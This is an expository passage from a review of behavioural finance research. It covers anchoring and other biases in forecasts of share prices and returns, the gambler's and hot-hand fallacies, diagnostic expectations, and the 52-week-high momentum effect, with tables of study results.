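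Hanaki and colleagues report that other experiments on chart formats have had mixed results. In one, the format had no significant effect on investment decisions. In another, forecasts five years ahead were more extreme when people saw returns, which would fit stronger extrapolation. In Hanaki and colleagues' own experiment, where forecasts moved the market price, asking for returns rather than prices made the market less stable, but the chart format had no significant effect. Some of the earlier studies used more frequent data for price lines than for return bars, so the amount of detail could have caused any difference they found. Glaser and colleagues avoided this by using monthly data for both.

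### Mistakes in converting between prices and returns

The optimism of people asked for returns does not seem to come from forgotten minus signs, which would be the simplest explanation. In the bonus study, students first said whether they expected a positive, zero or negative return (or a higher, equal or lower price). When Glaser and colleagues removed the 3.9% of forecasts that contradicted this answer, the effect of the return question did not shrink.

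Students may also have been reluctant to give a negative number. Someone who expects a price of 110 to fall can write 107, but someone who forecasts a return has to write −2.7%. People asked for returns were about 18 percentage points less likely to forecast a fall. To see how much this reluctance could matter, Glaser and colleagues took the median return on each chart and replaced 30% of the negative values with 1%, 2% or 3%. The average return rose by 0.6 percentage points, which is between a quarter and a third of the effect.

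Even this may overstate the effect of reluctance. The simulation assumes that reluctance caused the whole shortfall in negative forecasts, but anything else that made people more optimistic would also have reduced the number of such forecasts.

Faulty compounding would also make forecasts too high. Someone who sees a price rise from 100 to 150 in a year might divide 50% by 12 and get 4.2% a month, but 3.4% a month is enough because each gain builds on earlier gains. After a fall from 100 to 50, the same person would get −4.2%, which is also too high because the correct figure is −5.6%. When students estimated the average monthly return on price charts, their answers fitted this shortcut slightly better than they fitted the true average. But most price changes on the charts were much smaller than in these examples, so the shortcut would have raised the average forecast by only 0.1 points.

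The students were poor at reading returns from a price chart. When the true average monthly return was one percentage point higher, their estimates were about four points higher. Some of them may have reported something closer to the return for the whole year. This error exaggerates falls as much as rises, so it can't explain general optimism. The students' forecasts also responded much less to past returns than their estimates did, so they did not just forecast the return they thought they had seen.

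Compounding can't explain why return charts made people more pessimistic. If the price gains 10% one month and loses 10% the next, the bars average zero, but the price has fallen by 1%. Averaging the bars should therefore lead to forecasts that are slightly too high. In these experiments, the difference would have raised forecasts by 0.16 points, whereas return charts lowered them. Glaser and colleagues suggest that people who can't see a price line may favour numbers near the bottom of the range they have in mind. The group that saw returns and forecast prices gave some very low forecasts, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

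In the published version of the paper, Glaser and colleagues also rule out dividends as an explanation. A forecaster who is asked for a return could reasonably include dividends, while one who is asked for a price would leave them out. But the simulated assets paid no dividends, and the DAX, unlike most major indices, already includes them.

Whatever the exact mistakes were, people who checked their first thoughts made fewer of them. Glaser and colleagues gave the students seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. For each extra problem a student solved, the effect of the return question was 0.6 points smaller in the flat-fee study and 0.9 points smaller in the bonus study. The effect of the return chart shrank by similar amounts. Skill with probabilities and statistics made no significant difference, so the students probably did not lack the ability to convert the numbers. They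 may have gone with an answer that felt right.

Among the professionals, those who said they relied more on analytical tools than on intuition also showed a smaller effect, but the result was only marginally significant. Reliance on intuition helps predict who will make the mistake behind these forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high for returns and too low for prices.

### Anchoring on the size of the numbers

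Anchoring could explain both effects. Someone who sees prices of around 100 and has to forecast a return of a few per cent may adjust too little from the larger numbers and answer too high. Someone who sees returns and has to forecast a price may stay too close to the smaller numbers and answer too low. The two groups that had to convert between prices and returns made these errors.

Glaser and colleagues tested this in the bonus study by starting prices at 100 for half of the students and at 1,000 for the rest. If the students were anchoring on the prices, the higher prices should have produced larger effects. Even an anchoring index of 0.001 would raise a return forecast by 0.9 points when the anchor goes from 100 to 1,000. But the effect of the return question was about 0.4 points smaller with the higher prices, the effect of the return chart was almost unchanged, and neither difference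 was significant.

This is evidence against an anchor whose influence grows in proportion to its size. But the estimate has a standard error of about one point, so higher prices could have increased the effect of the return question by up to about 1.5 points without the study detecting it.

This is also a weak test of Epley and Gilovich's version of insufficient adjustment. Both 100 and 1,000 are absurd as monthly percentage returns. If someone considers anything from −6% to 6% plausible and adjusts downwards until they reach that range, they will stop at 6% from either starting point. The extreme dates for Einstein's visit to the United States seem to have worked this way. Displaying 5 and 10 would be more informative, because both are closer to plausible returns.

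The test also does not concern the anchors that matter most in forecasts of price changes, such as the last price or the last change. If a price question led people to start at the last price and adjust too little for the trend, they would extrapolate less than people asked for a return, as the group with price charts and price questions did. But the students who saw return bars and forecast prices also had the last price on the screen, and they gave past returns a total weight of 1.16 in the flat-fee study and 0.71 in the bonus study. A price question alone does not seem to keep people close to the last price. The end of a price line may attract more attention than a number in the corner of a chart.

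Anchoring on the last price would not explain why people who are asked for returns are generally optimistic, either. Someone who adjusts too little from the last price forecasts too small a rise after gains and too small a fall after losses, and these errors would roughly cancel out across the charts.

### Thinking in dollars

People can misjudge a price change even without converting between prices and returns, because they think in dollars. Shue and Townsend give the example of two companies of equal size, with share prices of $20 and $30, that each hire a highly skilled chief executive. An investor may remember that another company's share rose by $1 on similar news and expect both shares to do the same. That is a return of 5% for the first company and 3.3% for the second, although the returns should be equal.

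Their model allows for any mixture of thinking in percentages and thinking in dollars:

**return after news = correct return × (*k* / share price)^*θ***

Here *k* is the share price at which the dollar reaction is correct. Investors think entirely in percentages if *θ* is 0, so the share price doesn't matter, and entirely in dollars if *θ* is 1. Suppose the correct return is 4% and *k* is $25. With a *θ* of 0.5, the $20 share rises by about 4.5% and the $30 share by about 3.7%.

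The model predicts more volatile returns for lower-priced shares. Shue and Townsend found that volatility was 20% to 30% lower for a share with twice the price, which corresponds to a *θ* of about 0.3 to 0.5. If investors thought entirely in dollars, volatility would be 50% lower.

Low-priced shares often belong to small companies, which might be riskier anyway, but the relationship held after Shue and Townsend controlled for company size. Stock splits provide better evidence because they change the share price but not the business. Volatility rose by about 30% immediately after two-for-one splits and had not returned to its old level six months later. Companies usually announce splits about a month in advance, so news about the company is unlikely to explain a jump on the day of the split. Volatility also fell after reverse splits, which raise the share price.

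Lower share prices after a split might instead attract speculators, whose trading would make returns more volatile. Shue and Townsend consider this unlikely because the proportion of shares traded fell after splits, and more speculation should have raised it.

Investors could anchor on a dollar change they remember from another share and fail to adjust it for the difference in price. But they may also react to dollar amounts because newspapers and trading apps display them. Volatility is consistent with both explanations, and it doesn't measure what anyone expected. More direct evidence comes from a laboratory study by Henrik Svedsäter and colleagues, cited by Shue and Townsend, in which participants expected news to have a larger percentage effect on companies with lower share prices. Cohen (2026), in *Do Markets Think about Stocks Proportionally?*, likewise concludes from a survey about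 selling during downturns that investors respond to the nominal size of a price move.

Comparing starting prices of 100 and 1,000, as Glaser and colleagues did, does not test for this mistake. Multiplying every price on a chart by ten also multiplies every past change by ten, so a student who expected the last money change to repeat would forecast the same return in both cases. The mistake appears only when someone applies a dollar amount to a share with a different price. For example, if a two-for-one split cuts a share's price from $110 to $55, someone who still expects a monthly gain of $4 is forecasting a return of 7.3%, twice the return that $4 represented before the split.

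Thinking in dollars also affects reversals. If investors overreact to news about low-priced shares, later returns should correct more of the original move. Shue and Townsend found that both short-run and long-run reversals were stronger for these shares. Expecting a sharp move to reverse is therefore more justified when the share price is low, even if the investor is only anchoring on the old price.

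## Explanations of the same beliefs without anchoring

If researchers choose the anchor after seeing the forecast, anchoring can explain almost any price forecast but can't predict whether people will expect a rise, a fall or no change. For the share that rose from 100 to 106 and then to 110, a researcher can attribute a forecast of 107 to the old price of 100, a forecast of 112 to the last change, and a forecast of 110 to the last price.

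The objection is weaker when researchers choose the anchor before collecting the forecasts, because the results can then contradict anchoring. Glaser and colleagues started price charts at 100 or 1,000, and the larger numbers did not have the effect that anchoring predicted. Afrouzi and colleagues made people click on an older value, and forecasts moved away from the last value.

A successful test shows that an anchor can move a forecast, but not that anchors are the usual reason people expect trends or reversals. People also expect streaks to break when there is no price to anchor on, as when they bet on coin tosses. Several explanations of such beliefs involve no starting number.

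### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman used the name "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Someone who holds this belief expects even a few coin tosses to contain about as many heads as tails, so after three heads they think tails is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Rabin (2002), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, showed that the same belief can also lead people to overestimate how likely a streak is to continue.

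The working paper version (2000) reviews the evidence for the gambler's fallacy, including an experiment by Gold and Hester in which students watched tosses of a coin with a red side and a black side. After four reds in a row, they could take 70 points for certain or gamble on winning 100 points with the next toss. The certain points were chosen by 24 of the 29 students who needed another red to win, but by only 8 of the 30 who needed a black.

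Other students waited 24 minutes before the same toss. In that group, 18 of the 32 who needed a red took the certain points, compared with 13 of the 29 who needed a black. The students seemed to think a rest made the coin less likely to switch. The experimenters had reminded them of the earlier tosses, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Calling the expected even split between red and black an anchor wouldn't explain why the pause mattered.

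People also commit the fallacy when it costs them money. In a New Jersey lottery that Rabin discusses, everyone who picked the winning number shared the prize, so unpopular numbers paid more. Numbers that won again within a week paid $349 on average, compared with $260 for numbers that had not won in the previous eight weeks. Only eight wins were repeats within a week, but payouts were also higher for numbers that had won two to eight weeks earlier.

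To see how the same belief can produce both errors, suppose that equal numbers of financial analysts are bad, average and good, and that they succeed in a quarter, half and three-quarters of years respectively. Luck in one year has no effect on the next. In Rabin's model, a believer in the law of small numbers imagines an analyst's results as balls drawn from an urn and not put back. With four balls, an average analyst's urn starts with two successes and two failures. After one success, only one of the three remaining balls is a success, so the believer thinks an average analyst has a one-third chance of succeeding again, when the true chance is one-half.

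The believer is therefore too impressed when an unknown analyst succeeds twice. In the believer's mind, a good analyst does this half of the time (3/4 × 2/3), an average one a sixth of the time and a bad one never. The believer concludes that the analyst is good with a probability of 75%, while the correct figure is 64%. Rabin assumes that the believer imagines a full urn again after every two draws, which leads to these predictions for the next year:

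| Successes so far | Correct chance of another | Believer's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 2 | 64% | 69% |

The believer expects a failure after one success, but after two successes is too confident of a third. The pattern depends partly on when the urn is refilled, which Rabin admits is artificial. After a third success, the estimate would drop to 61%, below the correct 68%, because the believer would again be drawing from a partly used urn.

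The belief also leads people to see differences in skill where there are none. Suppose all analysts are average and an investor sees two years of results for many of them. Half will have one good year and one bad year. The investor would expect this of two-thirds of analysts if they were all average, but of only half if they were all either good or bad, and so decides that none is average. The same reasoning could persuade an investor that some shares have momentum when all of them follow random walks.

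### When luck fails to reverse

Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, developed a version without the urn. They treat each of a fund's returns as the sum of its managers' ability and luck, and assume that investors wrongly expect luck to reverse. If an investor knows that ability is constant, the forecast is:

**expected gap from the average = −0.2 × (last gap + 0.7 × the gap before + 0.49 × the one before that + ...)**

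Here a gap is a return minus the fund's average return. Rabin and Vayanos based the 0.2 and 0.7 on an experiment in which people made up random sequences of coin flips. After three heads in a row, participants chose heads only 30% of the time. Under the formula, an investor expects a larger reversal after a longer streak. If a fund beats its average by 2 percentage points in one month, the investor expects the next month's return to be 0.4 points below average. After three such months in a row, the investor expects it to be about 0.9 points below.

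Investors who don't know whether ability is constant have to explain why the reversals they expect keep failing to happen. They come to believe that ability varies more than it does. After a good return, they lower their next forecast because they expect luck to turn, but also raise it because better managers may have joined the fund.

The expectation that luck will turn fades faster than the belief in better managers. In one of Rabin and Vayanos's examples, the expectation about luck shrinks to about 30% of its size each period, and the belief about managers to 60%. Suppose a good month lowers the next month's forecast by 0.12 points because of luck and raises it by 0.10 because of ability, a net effect of −0.02. The same good month then changes the forecast for the following month by −0.036 and +0.06, or +0.024 in total. One good month therefore lowers the forecast by 0.02 points, two in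 a row leave it almost unchanged, and three raise it by about 0.03.

In this model, knowing more can make predictions worse. An investor who thinks the fund might have entirely new managers every month ends up predicting its returns correctly, because they see no reason to expect one manager's good luck to be followed by bad luck for the next. An investor who knows managers stay longer ends up making both mistakes.

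Rabin and Vayanos acknowledge that extending results from coin tosses to such settings is speculative. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2023), Rao and Hastie reviewed competing explanations of how people judge sequences and favoured one based on Rabin's version of the law of small numbers.

Basketball fans' belief in the "hot hand", the best-known example of a mistaken belief in streaks, may be partly right. Fans think that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again, and early studies found no such effect. But Miller and Sanjurjo (2015), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, proved that a standard measure of streaks is biased. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and works out what share of the tosses that follow a head are also heads. Averaged over all the sequences where this is possible, the share is 5/12,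 not 1/2. A player who scores half of the time after a success may therefore have a hot hand. The bias doesn't affect the evidence on bets about coins.

### Recent moves and long trends in trading records

Jin and Peng, in *The Law of Small Numbers in Financial Markets*, applied the idea to share prices. The investors in their model think price changes come from the quality of the asset, which varies slowly, and from noise, which they wrongly expect to reverse. They therefore expect recent moves to reverse and long trends to continue, and they most want to buy shares that have risen for years and have just fallen.

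Records from a US brokerage fit this description. Investors typically bought shares that had been rising from 36 months until about 5 months before the purchase and had then done much worse. The shares they sold had risen sharply in the month before the sale.

Jin and Peng also use the model to explain the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. Among shares bought within the previous month, investors were almost twice as likely to sell a winner as a loser. Among shares held for more than two years, they were about equally likely to sell either. Investors adding to a holding were 50% more likely to buy more of a loser than of a winner, and those who did this most also showed the strongest disposition effect.

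The results for short holding periods could also come from investors who compare the current price with what they paid. For a share bought three weeks ago, the gain since purchase is the same as the recent return. Returns before a purchase are better evidence, because a new buyer has no purchase price for comparison. However, a buyer might remember the higher price of a few months ago and think the share has become cheap, which would be anchoring.

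An earlier version of the paper (2024) tests the model using mutual funds' shareholdings. Jin and Peng assumed that a fund was more prone to the law of small numbers if the shares it held had done well over the long run but badly in recent months. Shares held by such funds showed stronger short-term momentum and stronger long-term reversals, as the model predicts. But a fund could hold such shares for many reasons, so this is indirect evidence about beliefs.

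### Counting past reversals

Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a related explanation in 1998. In their model, a company's earnings follow a random walk, but investors think earnings switch between a regime in which changes tend to reverse and one in which they tend to continue. Investors who have just seen several reversals think earnings are in the first regime and expect another reversal. After a long run in one direction, they think earnings have switched to the second.

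Robert Bloomfield and Jeffrey Hales tested this in 2002 with 38 MBA students at Cornell University, as Bao and colleagues describe. The students saw charts of random walks with equal-sized steps and knew the series were random. They still predicted that the last move would continue when the chart contained few reversals and reverse when it contained many.

Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Singapore students who also forecast real share prices. Each student named a price for a bet that paid 100 points if the next move was up and nothing if it was down. A student who considered both equally likely should have asked for about 50 points. The table shows how far the average price was from 50. A positive number means that students expected the last move to continue. Each number combines the results for a chart and its mirror image.

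| Reversals on the chart | Average difference from 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | +15.0 |
| 1 (three charts) | −7.2, +1.3 and +10.6 |
| 3 | +7.5 |
| 4 | +1.4 |
| 6 | −3.4 |
| 7 | +1.3 |

On average, each extra reversal reduced the price by about 1.2 points in the direction of the last move. But something besides the number of reversals must have mattered, because the three charts with one reversal produced very different answers. The position of the reversal may explain the differences. If a series rises for a long time and then falls once, someone who expects the rise to resume is also predicting that the last move will reverse.

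The result for the chart with no reversals is a problem for Rabin and Vayanos's model, which predicts that people who know a series is random will expect a reversal after a streak of any length, and a larger one after a longer streak. These students had read that the series worked like tosses of a fair coin, but they expected the longest streak to continue. They may not have believed the instructions, which also said that random walks almost always contain recognisable patterns.

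Another experiment favours Rabin and Vayanos's model over the regime model. In the regime model, people expect a reversal less with each further move in the same direction. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, this expectation can strengthen over the first few moves before it weakens, and they report that Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon observed this strengthening in the experiment.

Anchoring on the last change can't explain the effect of past reversals, because every change on the charts was the same size. Anchoring on the average change could explain it, since the average is large when all the changes go the same way and close to zero when they alternate. Andreassen's idea about attention also predicts this effect, because similar changes are more salient.

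Real share prices have many other patterns. In their stock charts, Bao and colleagues counted how often a popular trading indicator, based on moving averages of the price, switched between signalling a rise and a fall. Students followed the indicator slightly less when it had switched more often, but the effect was not statistically significant. A year of daily prices contains so many small reversals that people are unlikely to count them.

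The same students behaved differently in the two tasks. With the random walks, 57% predicted reversals more often than continuation and 25% did the opposite. With the share prices, 32% predicted reversals more often and 68% predicted continuation more often, though the researchers counted following the indicator's latest direction as predicting continuation. The two measures are not quite comparable, but the students who followed trends most in one task were no more likely to do so in the other (correlation −0.01). This counts against the idea that some people believe in trends and others in reversals, whatever they are forecasting.

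### Representativeness and diagnostic expectations

The law of small numbers is one case of representativeness, which Kahneman and Tversky described as the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type. Suppose 5% of companies will keep growing fast for the next decade. Of these, 80% have had five good years in a row, as have 10% of the other companies. A company with five good years in a row then has about a 30% chance of continuing to grow fast. An investor who considers only how much the company resembles a typical success will think the chance is much higher and forecast too high a price.

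Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this habit into a formula for forecasts, which they call diagnostic expectations. News makes some outcomes more likely than before, and these outcomes come to mind too easily. Forecasters therefore move in the right direction but go too far:

**diagnostic forecast = correct forecast + *θ* × (correct forecast − correct forecast before the news)**

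The number *θ* measures the exaggeration and is zero for a rational forecaster. If a share price follows a random walk and rises unexpectedly from 106 to 110, the correct forecast also rises from 106 to 110. With a *θ* of 0.5, the diagnostic forecast is 112. Someone who starts at the last price and adds half of the last change makes the same forecast.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts when people expected the rise. Suppose a price reliably rises by 4 a month. A rise from 106 to 110 is then no surprise, so the diagnostic forecast is the correct one, 114. Someone who adds half of the last change to the latest price still forecasts 112. Researchers could therefore separate the explanations by telling some people the next value in advance, then asking everyone to forecast the value after it.

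The basic diagnostic formula does badly in the persistence experiments of Afrouzi and colleagues. When each value is a fresh draw around a fixed average, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and a diagnostic forecaster should make no mistake, but participants overreacted most strongly in this case. The experiments also produced a negative estimated weight on the last change, which the formula never implies for series of this kind. However, the formula assumes that forecasters know how the series works, while the participants had to work this out from the chart. A version in which people also misjudge the persistence might fit better.

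### Good news that is already in the price

Some people expect high returns because they misunderstand how markets set prices. Suppose a company is expected to earn 5 per share each year, and its shares cost 100. Good news raises expected earnings to 5.50, and investors quickly bid the price up to 110. Someone who buys at 110 can expect to earn 5.50 a year, which is still 5% of the price. The news has improved the company's prospects without raising the return a new shareholder can expect.

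Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart (2024), in *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, found that many people overlook this. They described two scenarios for a company such as Nike, one with neutral news and one with good or bad news about future earnings. The news was four weeks old in both. Respondents then said which scenario would give the share a higher return over the next 12 months.

About 70% of academic experts predicted no difference. Among the general public, between 50% and 80% expected higher returns after good news or lower returns after bad news, depending on the scenario. About 75% of private investors and financial advisers did so, as did 51% of fund managers. An earlier version of the study (2023) reports that around 40% of the general public still expected the news to affect annual returns four years later.

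People could reasonably expect a higher return if they thought the market had underreacted to the news or the company had become riskier. But most members of the public, private investors and advisers justified their forecasts with sales, costs or profits. Asking people to imagine that the risk was the same in both scenarios, or that the price already reflected the news, did not significantly change the share who expected higher returns. Showing people two scenarios side by side may have encouraged them to look for a difference, but the experts saw the same scenarios and most found none.

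Andre and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake. Drawing people's attention to how traders and prices had reacted to the news had no effect, and explaining how to calculate a return had little. When they explained how expected earnings become part of the price, the share of people expecting higher returns after good news fell by 17 percentage points. In the earlier version, this explanation still had an effect a few days later. People had apparently noticed that the price would change, but didn't understand that the change would cancel out the benefit for new buyers.

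This neglect of equilibrium pricing could make people extrapolate past returns. A share that has risen a lot has often had good news about earnings, and someone who thinks good earnings mean good returns will expect it to keep rising. In a German household survey, people who neglected equilibrium pricing were more likely to extrapolate. This is only a correlation, and people who know little about markets may do both for other reasons. The explanation also doesn't account for why people would expect a rise to reverse.

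### What would separate the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts when one feature of a forecasting task changes and the rest stay the same.

| Explanation | A different old price in view | A longer streak | A different display of the same data | A question about returns instead of prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring on an old price | Forecast moves towards it | Larger expected reversal, because the gap grows | Stronger effect if the old price stands out | Perhaps a weaker effect |
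| Anchoring on the last change | No effect | No effect if the steps are equal | Stronger effect if changes stand out | Perhaps a stronger effect |
| Law of small numbers | No effect | Reversal, then continuation; only reversal if people know that the series is random | No effect | No effect |
| Belief in changing regimes | No effect | Steadily less reversal and more continuation | No effect | No effect |
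| Diagnostic expectations | No effect, unless it changes what people had expected | More continuation if the moves are surprising | No effect | No effect |
| Neglect of equilibrium pricing | No effect | More continuation if people take the streak as good news about earnings | No effect | No effect |

Experiments that changed the display or the question are the best evidence that beliefs about streaks or news don't fully explain the forecasts. Clicking on an old value changed people's forecasts, and so did asking for returns instead of prices, although neither gave them new information. These results favour anchoring or attention over the last four explanations but don't rule those out, because people can hold a mistaken belief about streaks and also be influenced by what is on the screen.

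Experiments on streaks can separate the law of small numbers from a belief in regimes, but they are less useful for testing anchoring. On a price chart, a longer rise also takes the price further from where it started, so a growing expectation of reversal fits both the law of small numbers and anchoring on an old price. If forecasters start to expect continuation after a long streak, that doesn't fit a fixed anchor. It would fit forecasters who change anchors, but researchers would have to say in advance when the change will happen.

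Trading records and surveys can't separate most of these explanations. When a share has been rising for two years, its price is far above its old level, the streak is long, recent changes stand out and the news has usually been good. An experiment could separate them by showing everyone the same recent returns while randomly varying the length of the earlier streak and an old price on the screen. If forecasts followed the old price among people shown the same streak, that would be evidence of anchoring. If forecasts depended only on the streak, the law of small numbers or a belief in regimes would be a better explanation.

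## Old highs and purchase prices as reference points in markets

If enough traders expect a price to fall back to an old level, they can cause it to keep rising. Suppose a share costs 105, its highest price of the past year is 110, and good news then makes it worth 120. Traders who remember the old high think 120 is a lot to pay. If they give the old high a weight of 0.2 and the correct value a weight of 0.8, they will pay 118. The price jumps to 118, then climbs to 120 over the following months as the company's results confirm the news. The later climb happens because traders thought the price had already risen too far, although on a chart it looks like the work of trend-followers.

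Thomas George and Chuan-Yang Hwang proposed this explanation in *The 52-Week High and Momentum Investing* (2004) to explain momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep outperforming those that have done badly. It also covers bad news. Suppose a second share has a one-year high of 100 and bad news makes it worth 60. With the same weights, traders value it at 68, and the price later drifts down to 60.

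The first share rises by 1.7% after the initial jump and the second falls by 12%. The sizes differ because the error is proportional to the gap between the old high and the correct value, and that gap is usually larger for shares that have fallen a long way. The weighted average underprices a share only if the share is worth more than its old high. So if traders anchor on the high in this simple way, most of the profit from exploiting their mistake should come from betting against shares far below their old highs.

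The high is an easy number to anchor on. *Nearness to the 52 week high and low prices, past returns* notes that the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* print daily lists of shares reaching new highs and lows.

### Price divided by the 52-week high

George and Hwang measured nearness to the high by dividing a share's current price by its highest price of the past year. The measure can separate shares with identical returns:

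| | Share A | Share B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price a year ago | 100 | 100 |
| Highest price since then | 110 | 180 |
| Price now | 108 | 108 |
| Return over the year | 8% | 8% |
| Price divided by 52-week high | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Someone who ranks shares by their return over the past year will treat A and B alike. George and Hwang's strategy is to buy A and sell B short, which means borrowing the share and selling it, hoping to buy it back for less.

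Using US data from 1963 to 2001, George and Hwang bought the 30% of shares nearest their highs, sold short the 30% furthest below theirs, and held both groups for six months. The first group outperformed the second by 0.45% a month, about the same as the 0.48% from ranking shares by their returns over the previous six months. Excluding January, when shares that have fallen a long way often rebound, the gap was about 1.2% a month. In a direct comparison, a share's nearness to its high predicted its future returns better than its past returns did.

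They also found that these returns did not reverse in later years. This fits their explanation, because a price that is slow to reach 120 should stop when it gets there. If trend-followers were driving the rise, they would probably push the price past 120, and it would later fall.

A later study, *The 52-week high, q theory and the cross-section of stock returns* (George, Hwang and Li, 2018), makes the absence of reversal less certain. It used data from 1972 to 2014 to predict returns separately for each month up to three years ahead. Shares near their highs did better at first but significantly worse at some longer horizons, and the relationship disappeared after month 28. Slow adjustment to news explains why these shares did better at first, but not why they later did worse.

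### All-time highs

The same reasoning should apply to a whole market. Li and Yu (2012), in *Investor attention, psychological anchors, and stock return predictability*, compared the Dow Jones index with its one-year high and its all-time high. If the index stands at 9,500, with a one-year high of 10,000 and an all-time high of 14,000, the ratios of the index to these highs are 0.95 and 0.68.

Li and Yu found that the market did better after the index had been close to its one-year high, but worse after it had been close to its all-time high. Both findings predict good returns when the index is near its one-year high but far below its all-time high. Their predictions conflict when the index reaches a new all-time high, because that is also a one-year high.

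Li and Yu use the first ratio to measure how much traders underreact to news and the second to measure how much they overreact. But anchoring on an old high can't explain the opposite signs on its own, because traders who hesitate to pay more than an old high should hesitate at both highs. Li and Yu need a second mistake, such as too much confidence after a long run of good news. People may well make both mistakes, and Rabin and Vayanos's model predicts something similar for short and long streaks.

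The result has also not held up well. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov retested both ratios on data ending in 2020.

| Ratio to | Estimated effect | *t*-statistic | Effect in first half | Effect in second half | Out-of-sample R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year high | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 | −0.23 | −0.57% |
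| All-time high | −0.09 | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.69 | −0.07% |

The effects have the signs that Li and Yu reported, but chance is an unlikely explanation only when a *t*-statistic is around 2 or more in size. The effect of the one-year high also changed sign between the two halves of the data. The last column compares forecasts based on each ratio with forecasts that always used the average past return. Both numbers are negative, so the ratios made forecasts slightly worse.

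The retest gives a separate result for each ratio, which may be a little unfair to Li and Yu because the two ratios tend to rise together, and if their effects are opposite, each can hide the other. Still, many predictors of market returns have failed in the same way. In the published version of the retest, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) used data to the end of 2021 and found that more than a third of 29 recently proposed variables had lost their statistical support even without an out-of-sample test.

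### Looking for the mistaken forecasts

George and Hwang inferred traders' beliefs from later price movements. Birru (2014), in *Psychological Barriers, Expectational Errors, and Underreaction to News*, looked for more direct evidence of those beliefs. If people are too pessimistic about shares near their highs, these companies should tend to report higher earnings than analysts forecast. Companies whose shares are far below their highs should tend to report lower earnings than forecast.

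Birru found both patterns in earnings surprises, and analysts' price targets suggested the same errors. The price targets are more direct evidence of mistaken beliefs than trading profits are, because analysts had written down their forecasts. Birru also found that share prices drifted upwards after good earnings news only when they were near the 52-week high.

It still doesn't show that the high caused the mistake. A share near its high has usually had good news lately, and an analyst who is slow to take in any news will be too pessimistic about that share and too optimistic about one that has recently collapsed. Shares A and B would be a better test, since their returns over the year are equal and only their highs differ.

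Huang, Lin and Xiang (2021), in *Psychological barrier and cross-firm return predictability*, partly avoid this difficulty by looking at news about a company's customers, which is less likely to be the reason the company's own share is near its high. If a car maker announces higher sales, shares in its tyre supplier should rise too, but they often take a while. Huang and colleagues found that this delay depended in part on how close the supplier's share was to its 52-week high, and that the high also dampened analysts' reactions to such news.

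Option prices also reflect what traders expect. An option's implied volatility is the size of future price moves that would justify its price. According to *How the 52-week high and low affect option-implied volatilities*, implied volatility falls as a share approaches its 52-week high or low, and volatility rises once the price breaks through. Traders seem to expect the old high to act as a ceiling and the old low as a floor. Volatility usually rises when prices fall, so the drop in implied volatility near the low is especially hard to explain by the ordinary behaviour of shares. But traders who expect smaller moves near an old high may be right, because prices will move less if other people hesitate to trade beyond it.

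### Investment and risk

Shares near their highs might earn more for reasons that involve no mistake. George and his co-authors developed one such explanation in the 2018 paper, from a theory of how companies invest. A company should keep investing until the return on one more unit of investment equals the return its shareholders require. In the simplest version, with only two periods, this gives:

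**expected return = (1 + expected profitability) / (1 + *c* × investment / assets) − 1**

Here *c* measures how costly it is to expand quickly. Suppose *c* is 1 and two companies each invest 5% of their assets. One expects profits of 15% of assets and the other 10%. The formula gives expected returns of 9.5% and 4.8%. The more profitable company has more reason to expand, so if it invests no more than the other, its shareholders must require a higher return. With more periods, expected growth in investment also raises the expected return.

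A company whose share price is near its high has probably had no recent disaster. George and colleagues found that such companies later earned higher profits and increased their investment faster. Nearness to the high predicted returns most strongly for the kinds of company where it best predicted profits and investment growth, such as small and young ones. The reversal in returns at longer horizons fits this account better than slow reaction to news, because the link between nearness to the high and investment growth also turned negative.

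They then tested whether a model based on this theory could explain the returns. The model compares each share with the market and with portfolios that capture the effects of company size, investment and profitability. The most demanding test used a portfolio that held shares near their highs in companies whose assets were growing slowly, and sold short shares far below their highs in companies whose assets were growing fast. The table shows the monthly return that each model left unexplained.

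| Model | All shares, larger companies weighted more | Smallest companies excluded, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fama and French's five factors | 0.88% | 1.10% |
| Carhart's model, which includes momentum | 0.61% | 0.75% |
| Investment-based model | 0.34% | 0.56% |

The investment-based model did best in both columns. The 0.34% is not statistically significant, and the 0.56% is only just significant (*t* = 2.06). In the simpler comparison between the tenth of shares nearest their highs and the tenth furthest below them, the model left no significant gap for any holding period.

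This weakens the case for anchoring less than it might seem. The equation describes how a company responds to the return shareholders expect, but not why they expect it. If traders anchored on an old high keep a share too cheap, raising money will be expensive for the company, so it will put off some investment until the price recovers. It will then have high expected returns and fast investment growth, as the theory predicts. George and colleagues accept that investors may have underreacted to good news. Profitable companies' shares may also have done well because investors were slow to react to their profits, in which case the profitability portfolio's returns would reflect the same kind of mistake that the portfolio is supposed to rule out.

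*Industry information and the 52-week high effect* argues more directly for anchoring. Standard risk factors did not explain the effect. Institutions, presumably more sophisticated than private investors, bought shares close to their highs and sold shares far below them. The effect came mainly from slow reaction to news about whole industries, especially good news. If the returns compensated investors for risk, it is unclear why they would depend so much on whether the news concerned an industry or a single company.

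Volatility causes a different problem, because shares far below their highs tend to be volatile, which makes both large gains and large losses more common. *Insider Purchases Far Below the 52-Week High* (2026) reports that in very small companies, insider purchases far below the high were more often followed by a gain of over 10%. Most of that difference in frequency disappeared once gains were measured against each share's volatility, although the difference in average returns was real.

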